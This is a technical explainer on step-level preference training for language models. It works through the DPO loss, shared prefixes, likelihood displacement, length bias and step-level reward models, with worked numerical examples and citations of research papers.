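# Step-level preference training: learning from pairs of continuations that share a prefix

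## What is a preference between two continuations of the same partial answer?

Step-level preference training is a family of methods for improving large language models, the programs that generate text in assistants such as ChatGPT. Each training example contains a partial answer to a problem, two ways of continuing it, and a label showing which continuation a person, another model or an automatic check judged better. Most experiments involve mathematics, where solutions run over many lines and an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. Others involve agents, which are programs that pursue a task through a series of actions.

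The more familiar practice compares two complete answers to the same question. Both use the same statistical model of comparison and can use nearly the same loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), but they differ in how much text each judgement covers.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each point the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the model starts again from the longer text. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, describe a model's reasoning in just these terms, as repeated next-token prediction. If $x$ is the problem and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole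 answer is a product over tokens, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and the situation is the *prefix*, the problem plus the part of the answer written so far. Trainers also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the policy for drifting far from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a learned measure of quality is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

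A *step* is one unit of continuation after a prefix, and convention determines where it ends. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) adds the words "Let's think step by step. Step 1:" to each problem so that the model numbers its steps and a program can cut the text at each number. Line breaks can also mark steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists finer and coarser choices: one method scores single tokens, two others merge adjacent steps, and another places the boundaries according to the model's confidence. For an agent, a step is usually one action, such as a command or a click, that it takes after observing its surroundings.

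The choice of unit matters because a long step can contain both a good idea and a mistake, and a single verdict has to cover both. A single token, however, seldom means enough by itself to be judged right or wrong.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons, a trainer needs a rule that connects "A beat B" with some underlying score. The usual rule goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose each answer $y$ to a problem $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

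$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings also estimates the chance that one beats the other.

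The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding a quantity $f(x)$ that depends only on the problem to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons between answers to one problem therefore carry no information about how good either answer is in absolute terms. Under the formula, a judge also almost never errs when the gap between scores is wide, but real judges sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a human rater responds at random.

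Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method before 2023, uses the formula in two stages. Trainers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then adjust the policy by reinforcement learning so that its answers earn high reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning by building the score out of the policy's own probabilities. The score of an answer is

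$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the loss for whole answers is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of comparisons in it, so the loss is an average. The preferred answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the dispreferred one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The score $\hat r(x,y)$ is an *implicit reward* that measures how much more or less likely the policy is than the reference model to generate the answer. The expression inside the logarithm of the loss is the Bradley-Terry probability of the preference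 that the judge expressed.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted probability of the observed preference is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the difference in implicit reward becomes $0.5\,(\log 2 + \log 2) = \log 2$, the predicted probability rises to two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41.

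### The credit problem

A comparison of whole answers attaches a single verdict to what may be hundreds of tokens, with no indication of which of them earned it. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the problem of credit assignment, and it is visible in the gradient of the DPO loss, the direction in which training moves the parameters. For one pair, an update that lowers the loss moves them along

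$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\ell_w - \ell_l\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the preferred and the dispreferred answer. The factor in front is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and small when it already ranks the pair correctly. There is one such factor per pair. Since the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the same factor multiplies the term for every token. The update favours each token of the preferred answer and disfavours each token of the dispreferred one, wherever the fault lies.

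Lai and colleagues argue that training on preferences between whole answers does real harm in mathematics, because most wrong solutions begin well and go wrong partway through. Rejecting the whole solution also discourages the correct steps before the error. Conversely, a solution may reach the right final answer through a faulty step, and training on whole answers then reinforces that step.

Some of the misplaced credit averages out over a large dataset, though, because sound opening steps appear in preferred answers as well as dispreferred ones. If two answers open with exactly the same words, the terms for those words cancel, since they appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But the cancellation ends at the first difference, and two independently sampled solutions rarely match word for word for long. The credit problem therefore adds noise to whole-answer training, and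 how much that noise hurts the results is an empirical question.

Researchers gradually extended preference learning to single reasoning steps. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry model to short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Later researchers applied the approach to language models, comparing complete replies instead of clips, and DPO simplified the training in 2023. In June 2024, Lai and colleagues applied the DPO loss to the first wrong step of a solution and a correct replacement for it. In February 2025, *Full-Step-DPO* used a loss based on automatically generated rewards for the steps.

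### One pair in full

Lai and colleagues print an item from their dataset. The problem asks for the least positive integer $x$ such that $x + 4609$ leaves a remainder of 2104 on division by 12. Taken literally this is impossible, since such a remainder cannot exceed 11. The intended reading is that $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the *same* remainder, which mathematicians write as $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$. The pair looks like this:

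| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Prefix | The problem, then three steps. Step 1 writes the congruence $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$. Step 2 rearranges it to $x \equiv 2104 - 4609 \pmod{12}$. Step 3 computes $2104 - 4609 = -2505$. The prefix ends with the words "Step 4:". |
| Dispreferred step | Add 12 until the number is positive: $-2505 + 12 \cdot 210 = 30$. |
| Preferred step | Divide $-2505$ by 12, which gives $-208$ with remainder $-9$. Add 12 to get a positive remainder: $-9 + 12 = 3$. So $-2505 \equiv 3 \pmod{12}$. |

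The dispreferred step contains an arithmetic error. Since $12 \cdot 210 = 2520$, the sum is 15, not 30. In the original solution, the model continued from 30 to a final answer of 6. The preferred step arrives at 3, which is correct because $3 + 4609 = 4612$, and both 4612 and 2104 leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 12.

Both continuations start from the same three correct steps, so the comparison covers only what comes after "Step 4:", and training on the pair neither rewards nor penalises the shared steps. Lai and colleagues minimise the DPO loss with the prefix in place of $x$ and the two steps in place of the two answers.

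Even so, the two steps differ in more than the slip. The plan in the dispreferred step is sound, since adding 209 twelves to $-2505$ gives 3, and adding 210 gives 15, which a further line would reduce to 3. Only the number 30 is wrong. The preferred step also uses division instead of repeated addition, is longer, includes comments on the working, and ends by stating the congruence. Training on this pair favours all of those features together with the correct arithmetic. The credit problem therefore remains, though it now covers a few sentences instead of a whole solution.

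### Labels, clips and chat replies

*GPO* (2025), a paper on training models at the critical steps of their reasoning, writes a step-level pair as a tuple $(x, [y_{0:i-1}, y_i^+], [y_{0:i-1}, y_i^-])$. Both halves contain the problem $x$ and the earlier steps $y_{0:i-1}$, and only step $i$ differs. In the paper's analysis, the reference model generates both versions of step $i$, as in the item above. The notation does not specify what makes $y_i^+$ better. Lai and colleagues judge steps by correctness, whereas *GPO* uses the advantage, which is how far a step raises the expected result above the average for the steps the model would take at that point.

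A step-level pair ranks two continuations of the same prefix, whereas a correct/incorrect label applies to a single step. In PRM800K, a dataset that Liu and colleagues discuss, human annotators judged the individual steps of solutions. Models usually learn from such labels through binary cross-entropy, a loss that compares a predicted probability of correctness with the label. Two correct steps receive the same label even if one nearly finishes the problem and the other merely restates it, but a pair can rank them. A pair gives only this relative ranking, so both of its steps may be wrong. Two steps with different labels can form a pair if they share a prefix, but the labels can't be reliably recovered from the pair.

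Published descriptions sometimes conflate labeling steps as correct with choosing between continuations. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Step-DPO as a way of assigning correctness labels to the steps of a fixed solution, although the loss of Lai and colleagues takes pairs as its input. The paper's own procedure separates the two operations. A process reward model, which scores individual steps, first marks each step of a generated solution as 1 or 0. The procedure then pairs solutions that diverge at a particular step, and the preferred solution is the one that stays correct through that step.

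The shared prefix also separates these pairs from the comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected. Their raters watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The clips generally began from different states, because the researchers did not assume that they could return the system to an arbitrary state. Wilson and colleagues had made that assumption in 2012. Christiano and colleagues' agents still learned well from the comparisons, but the researchers acknowledge that different starting points make a judgement harder to interpret. A simulated robot may look better in one clip merely because it was already upright when the clip began. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a quantity $f(x)$ that depends only on the starting point $x$ cancels when both items start from the same $x$. With two different starting points it need not cancel, and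 the judgement can then reflect the situation as much as the behaviour. With text, it is easy to give both continuations the same starting point, because anyone can restore a model's situation in the middle of an answer by feeding in the same tokens again.

Preference data for chat assistants already compare replies that share a prefix. Rafailov and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each transcript ends in two alternative replies and a label for the one that a human preferred, so the shared prefix is the conversation up to that point. Another of their experiments is closer to a step-level comparison. The model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, and an automatic sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was better. Step-level training is new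 in that the shared prefix ends partway through the model's own answer, where the problem is still unsolved and a judge has to assess a step before seeing its outcome.

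## How does such a pair train a language model directly?

The DPO loss applies to single steps as well as whole answers because its derivation requires only a context, a set of possible continuations, which need not be complete answers, and a score for each. Deriving the loss at a single prefix also shows why the two continuations have to share it.

### The best policy at one prefix

Write $h$ for the prefix, $a$ for a step that might follow it and $r(h,a)$ for the score of that step. The score may stand for correctness, for the expected final result or for anything else that depends only on the prefix and the step. Training should raise the average score without taking the policy far from the reference model:

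$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\, r(h,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it.

This problem has an exact solution. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short proof for whole answers that carries over to a single prefix. Define

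$$\pi^*(a\mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\, e^{r(h,a)/\beta}}{Z(h)}, \qquad Z(h) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\, e^{r(h,a)/\beta}.$$

The normalising term $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(h)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero, its minimum, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference probability of each step by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divides by $Z(h)$.

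Suppose a prefix has three possible next steps, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under the reference model. Let their scores be 1, 0 and 0, and let $\beta = 0.4$. The factor for the good step is $e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, so $Z(h) \approx 5.47$, and the best policy gives the three steps probabilities of about 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04.

### From the solution to a loss

Nobody can compute $Z(h)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible step. DPO gets around this by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

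$$r(h,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h).$$

The score equals the implicit reward plus a term that depends on the prefix alone. In the example the implicit rewards of the first two steps are 0.32 and −0.68, the extra term is 0.68, and the sums return the scores 1 and 0. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If the preferred step $a_w$ and the dispreferred step $a_l$ follow the same prefix, $\beta \log Z(h)$ appears once with each sign and disappears. With the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

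$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\beta g), \qquad g = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid h)}.$$

Lai and colleagues train with this loss, averaged over the dataset, and set $\beta$ to 0.5 for their model with 72 billion parameters and 0.4 for the others. The quantity $g$ is the log-ratio gap. A gap of 2 means that the odds of the preferred step against the dispreferred one have grown by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, since training began. An update that lowers the loss moves the parameters along

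$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_w\mid h) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_l\mid h)\big].$$

The factor in front shrinks as the gap widens. For $\beta = 0.4$:

| Log-ratio gap $g$ | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Factor in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.048 |
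| 10 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The prefix is only input, so the gradient has no term for predicting its tokens. An update can still change the prefix's probability, because all probabilities come from the same parameters, but the loss does not depend on that probability.

Two steps that follow different prefixes, $h_w$ and $h_l$, leave a remainder, $\beta\log Z(h_w) - \beta\log Z(h_l)$. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has this remainder because it compares two complete answers token by token, even after they diverge. It keeps the ratio $Z(h_l)/Z(h_w)$ in the loss as a weight and estimates it with a small network attached to the language model. When the winning answer was already ahead before the current token, the weight drops below one, and training attributes less of the preference to that token. On six general benchmarks, Llama 3 8B averaged 70.4 with this method and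 66.2 with DPO. The method also changes the shape of the loss, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight.

Oi and colleagues instead subtract $\beta \log Z$ from the score before they apply the Bradley-Terry formula, which removes the remainder by definition. This assumes that the labels follow the adjusted scores, which leave out how good each prefix was. Neither the weight nor this assumption is necessary when the two continuations share a prefix.

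### Whole answers with an identical opening

In ordinary whole-answer DPO, too, the terms for an identical opening cancel. If training cut the probability of the opening to a third of its reference value, this would add $0.4 \log(1/3) \approx -0.44$ to each implicit reward, and the loss would not change. Whole-answer DPO on a pair with the same opening is therefore identical to step-level DPO in which each "step" runs to the end of the answer.

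The complaint that DPO discards correct early steps therefore holds only when the two answers word the same correct step differently. If the preferred answer opens with "Subtract 4609 from both sides" and the dispreferred one with "Rearrange the congruence", the update raises the probability of the first phrase and lowers that of the second, although both are sound. Independently sampled solutions usually differ in this way. A trainer can avoid the problem without a new loss by sampling both answers from a common opening.

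### Where to branch and how much to keep

When two continuations share a prefix, the trainer must choose where they branch and how much of the text after that point to include in the loss. Lai and colleagues branch at the first error and include only one step. Their congruence problem shows an advantage of stopping early. After the error that produced 30, the wrong solution continues "So $x \equiv 30 \pmod{12}$", which correctly carries over the number from the line before. A loss on the whole continuation would make that correct inference less likely too.

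The drawback is that most of the solution goes untrained. *Full-Step-DPO* objects that Step-DPO optimises only the first incorrect step. *Beyond Step Pruning*, by Zhao, Min and colleagues, raises the same objection and branches along the whole length of a worked solution. *CPL* (2024) grants that branching at the first error may give more accurate preferences, but argues that it explores too little of the space of possible reasoning. The algebra cannot settle this dispute, because it guarantees a clean comparison only at prefixes in the dataset, and the trained policy may well reach others.

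Oi and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They train on pairs of complete answers but divide each answer into segments and give every segment its own logistic term. If $d_i$ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's on segment $i$, DPO uses $-\log\sigma\big(\sum_i d_i\big)$, and their loss is $-\sum_i \log \sigma(d_i)$. DPO scales the update for the whole pair by one factor, whereas their loss scales each segment separately, with a smaller factor where the policy already favors the preferred answer more strongly. An identical opening still doesn't affect training, since $d_i$ is zero there for every policy and the term is the constant $\log 2$.

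Oi and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Splitting answers into two segments brought no consistent gain. With 128 segments or more, every model did better than with DPO on both GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems. With 256 segments, Llama-3-8B rose from 64.4% to 68.1% on GSM8K, and Qwen-3-8B rose from 87.0% to 88.1%. The cuts fell at fixed fractions of the answer, regardless of its logic, and in a short solution each of 256 segments is roughly one token. The result therefore supports weighting an answer piece by piece, but it is not evidence that reasoning steps are the right pieces.

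### Losses in which the prefix does not cancel

Several popular changes to DPO lose the cancellation when a trainer applies them to whole answers. Length normalisation is one. SimPO, which Oi and colleagues use for comparison, dispenses with the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Write $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer. A shared opening $h$ then contributes

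$$\beta \log \pi_\theta(h\mid x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

to the difference in scores. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the dispreferred one 100, the bracket is −0.005, and making the common opening *less* likely lowers the loss. With the lengths exchanged, training makes the opening more likely. Here a correct early step can indeed lose probability although both answers contain it word for word, merely because the better answer is longer. A step-level version that treats the prefix as input and divides only by the length of the step avoids the problem.

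Another common change adds the term $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, with a positive weight $\alpha$, to keep the preferred answer likely. Applied to a whole answer, this term trains the model to imitate the shared prefix as well as the continuation. That is harmless if the prefix is correct, but if it contains an undetected mistake, the term reinforces the mistake, which plain DPO would not do. Applying the term only to the preferred step removes the prefix from the loss again.

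### Do shared prefixes weaken or confuse DPO?

Two papers claim that shared text itself hinders training. *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024), which introduces a method that learns from ranked lists of solutions, states that shared stretches of reasoning lower the reward margin and may keep the model from telling two answers apart. The reward margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. But the paper also notes, below its formula for the margin, that a step with identical content in both answers contributes exactly zero, and a contribution of zero cannot lower the margin.

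A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, because two ten-step solutions that share eight steps have only two steps in which to build up a margin, so their margin may well stay smaller than that of two unrelated solutions. But a smaller margin makes the factor in the gradient larger, as the table above shows, and the entire update goes to the steps that differ. Liao and colleagues multiply each step's contribution by one plus the similarity of the two steps' meanings. This is an odd way to direct training towards the steps that matter, because the contribution of an identical step stays at zero and that of a close paraphrase nearly doubles.

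Zhao and colleagues write that shared prefixes "can confuse the DPO loss" because the loss requires a large gap in likelihood between the two responses, but the derivation of DPO contains no such requirement. At the start of training, the log-ratio gap is zero for every pair, however similar the texts. Their example does show a real problem, but it is caused by paraphrase rather than shared text. They sampled three solutions to a problem about the coefficient of $x^{504}$ in $(2+x)^{505} - x^{505}$. One opens by saying that we can use the binomial theorem, another says that we will first consider the binomial expansion, and the third goes straight to expanding and subtracting. These openings have the same meaning but different wording, so they do not cancel, and DPO would favour one phrasing over another for no mathematical reason. An identical prefix would cancel and avoid this problem.

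### Labels that never vary

The derivation assumes that preferences vary as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If a fraction $q$ of judgements favours $a_w$ over $a_l$, the loss is lowest when the gap $g$ satisfies $\sigma(\beta g) = q$, which gives training a definite target at which it can stop. With $\beta = 0.4$, the target gap is 2 for a 69% majority and about 5.5 for a 90% majority.

Labels for mathematics are seldom like this. A step with an arithmetic slip is wrong every time it is checked, so $q = 1$ and no finite gap satisfies the equation. The loss keeps falling towards zero as $g$ grows without bound. For any $\beta$, training therefore pushes the probability of the dispreferred step towards zero relative to that of the preferred one. The KL penalty of the original problem no longer determines where training ends, and a larger $\beta$ only makes the gradient fade at a smaller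 gap.

In practice, the training schedule limits the gap. Lai and colleagues use a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and train models with 7 billion parameters for eight epochs and those above 30 billion for four. The final gap also depends on how much different pairs change the shared parameters in conflicting ways.

Fixed labels also weaken a theoretical result in favour of step-level training. *GPO* contains a theorem that step-level DPO, with preferences determined by the advantage $A$, has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that imitates each step with weight $e^{A/\beta}$. This follows from the closed-form solution, because the policy that best imitates steps from the reference model under those weights is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{A/\beta}$, which is $\pi^*$ with the advantage as its score. The action value would give the same policy, because it differs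 from the advantage by an amount that depends only on the prefix. This equivalence depends on labels that vary with the size of the advantage. If the label always names the step with the higher advantage, small and large differences in advantage produce identical data, and both push the gap towards infinity.

One fix is to add the missing information about size back to the loss. *CPL* does this at the step level with estimates of the advantages, noting that differences in advantage vary widely from pair to pair. Label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with some small probability, makes the target finite again. Some tree-search methods derive that probability from visit counts. A uniform probability of 10% would put the target at the gap of 5.5 mentioned above, but every pair would then have the same target.

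### When the preferred step becomes less likely

The loss depends on the *difference* between two log-ratios, and a difference can grow while both terms fall. Return to the prefix with three possible steps, and suppose that training has this result:

| | Preferred step | Dispreferred step | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability after training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

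The gap is $\log(0.30/0.40) - \log(0.05/0.40) = \log 6 \approx 1.79$. With $\beta = 0.4$, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.398, but the preferred step has lost a quarter of its probability, and the policy now usually writes something that no judge has looked at. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. The closed-form solution raised the preferred step's probability to 0.89 because it used a score for every step, whereas a pair fixes only the difference between two of the scores. The displaced policy is also an optimum of the original problem for some scores that rank the unjudged text highest.

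Displacement can arise from training on this pair because language models share parameters between continuations. If each step had its own independently adjustable score, every update would raise the preferred step's score and lower the dispreferred step's by the same amount, so the probability of the preferred step could only grow. In the simplified case where each step is one token, the model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector and the token's own vector.

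Let the token vectors be $(1, 0.5)$ for the preferred token, $(1, -0.5)$ for the dispreferred one and $(0, 1.32)$ for a third. With the hidden vector at $(0.69, 0)$, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. DPO pushes the hidden vector along the difference between the first two token vectors, which is $(0,1)$. When it reaches $(0.69, 1.79)$, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, as in the table. Because the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar vectors, moving along the direction that separates them raises the preferred token's logit only slightly. The third token's vector lies along that direction, so its logit rises more and it gains the most probability.

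Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues showed in *Smaug* (2024) that DPO on complete answers can lower the probability of the preferred answer when the two answers differ in only a few tokens, as often happens in mathematics. Part of their explanation concerns the text after the difference. Suppose one answer has the right number, the other has a wrong one, and both continue with the same word. The model gives this word a probability of 0.95 after the right number and 0.80 after the wrong one. The gradient on the word's score is then $(1 - 0.95) - (1 - 0.80) = -0.15$. If both contexts use the same parameters, the update makes the word less likely, even in the preferred answer. This is another reason to cut a pair soon after the branch.

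In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues traced displacement to pairs whose preferred and dispreferred responses have similar hidden representations. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

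The two groups propose different remedies. Pal and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\lambda \max\big(0, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)$ from the gap. The penalty applies only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. With an example value of $\lambda = 10$, the displaced policy in the table would have a loss of 0.93, higher than the initial 0.693. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of each pair's hidden representations and filter out the pairs with the highest scores.

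Filtering out similar pairs suits step-level training poorly, because the pair that locates an error most precisely is two steps that differ only in one number, and a similarity filter would tend to discard it. The penalty keeps such pairs. If a trainer computes the penalty on the preferred step alone, it also leaves the prefix out of the loss, whereas a penalty computed on whole answers includes the prefix.

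*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites a theoretical analysis which found that DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. This tendency is visible in the loss formula, where the slope with respect to each probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the preferred step has probability 0.30 and the dispreferred step 0.05, the loss is six times as sensitive to the dispreferred step's probability. According to the survey, this imbalance explains why DPO depends so much on the quality of the supervised training before it.

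A rising reward margin therefore does not show that training is going well. Lai and colleagues report that the margin levels off under whole-answer DPO, and they interpret this as a sign that the model cannot pinpoint errors. But in the worked case, the margin rises from 0 to 0.72 while the preferred step becomes less likely. Plotting the two log-probabilities separately is more informative. Oi and colleagues do this for four models and report that their segmented loss makes preferred answers more likely and dispreferred ones less likely, with a clearer effect for finer segments. This is encouraging, but the curves describe whole answers to grade-school problems and do not show whether pairs of nearly identical steps behave as well.

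### Steps of unequal length

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer step has more terms that can add to it. Suppose the preferred step has 60 tokens and the dispreferred one 25, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, regardless of content. The gap becomes $60 \times 0.02 - 25 \times 0.02 = 0.7$, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.563, although the policy has learned nothing about correctness. If preferred steps are longer throughout a dataset, as correct steps with full working often are, the model can lower its loss by favouring length. The problem is worse for agents, whose actions range from a single click to a long command.

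Averaging over tokens removes this particular shortcut, since both steps in the example would then gain 0.02. But it also loosens the connection to the problem from which DPO starts. Dividing the two scores by different step lengths also divides the two copies of $\beta \log Z(h)$ by different numbers, so they no longer cancel. A length-normalised loss can still work well, but the support for it has to come from empirical results.

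For chat, Oi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often an AI judge preferred its replies to a baseline's, with a correction for length. DPO reached 40.3%, SimPO 44.7% and their segmented loss 45.8%. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so SimPO and the segmented loss both improve on DPO, but the difference between them is too small to interpret.

Comparing answers in small segments does not remove the effect of length either. The same researchers found that their loss makes solutions "slightly longer" than DPO does. The change is small for most models, but for Gemma-3-12B on competition problems, the average length rose from 895 to 2,192, while accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

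### Processing the prefix once

A shared prefix can also save computation. Standard DPO software processes the prefix twice, once with the preferred continuation and once with the dispreferred one. This repetition is unnecessary because a language model's computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it is the same for the prefix in both sequences.

Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, put the prefix, the preferred continuation and the dispreferred continuation into one sequence. A mask in the attention layers, the parts of the model that let one token draw on others, stops the dispreferred continuation from using the preferred one. They also number the positions as if each continuation directly followed the prefix. The log-probabilities are the same as when each continuation is processed separately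 with its own copy of the prefix.

If the prefix has $p$ tokens and each continuation $c$, and running time is proportional to the number of tokens, the ideal speed-up is

$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}.$$

This ratio is 1.14 for a 100-token problem with 300-token answers and 1.75 for a 300-token prefix with 50-token steps. It approaches 2 as the prefix grows. The potential gain is therefore larger for step-level pairs than for pairs of whole answers.

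Measured gains are somewhat lower. Wang and Hegde report training at 1.1 to 1.5 times the usual speed on six preference datasets, with no effect on convergence. When several examples were packed into one sequence, the speed-up was 1.3 to 1.6 times on five of the datasets and 1.17 times on the sixth, where prompts are short relative to the answers. On a mathematics dataset whose prefixes were typically about four times as long as each continuation, the speed-up with packing was 1.57 times, close to the ideal of about 1.66.

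## How does such a pair train a reward model?

A step-level pair can also train a separate reward model that takes a prefix and a candidate step and returns a numerical score. This step-level reward model usually guides a search, in which the policy generates several possible next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search program continues from the highest-scoring. To build the reward model, a trainer typically copies a language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score.

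### The loss and what it leaves undetermined

Write $r_\phi(h,a)$ for the score of step $a$ after prefix $h$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(h,a_w) - r_\phi(h,a_l)\big).$$

Unlike in step-level DPO, the score is a free output, so $\beta$ and the reference model disappear.

As before, the loss and its gradient stay the same if we add to every score a term $b(h)$ that depends only on the prefix, because $b(h)$ cancels in the difference between the two scores.

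The reward model therefore need not learn how hard a problem is. Take two prefixes, one from an easy problem and one from a hard problem, with these chances of reaching the right answer:

| | Better step | Worse step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prefix | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hard prefix | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The variance of the four numbers is 0.1325, of which 0.1225 comes from the difference between the two prefixes. A model trained by regression on these numbers could eliminate 92% of its squared error by learning to tell easy problems from hard ones, while still giving both steps after each prefix the same score. Learning that distinction does not reduce the pairwise loss, which falls only when the model scores the better step above the worse one.

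Scores from different prefixes, however, have no common scale. A model that scores the easy steps 0.9 and 0.7 and the hard ones 5.2 and 5.0 has the same loss as one that returns the true chances. This does not matter when a search compares steps that follow the same prefix, but it does when the search must drop one of two partial solutions from distant branches, or when a program abandons any attempt whose score falls below a threshold.

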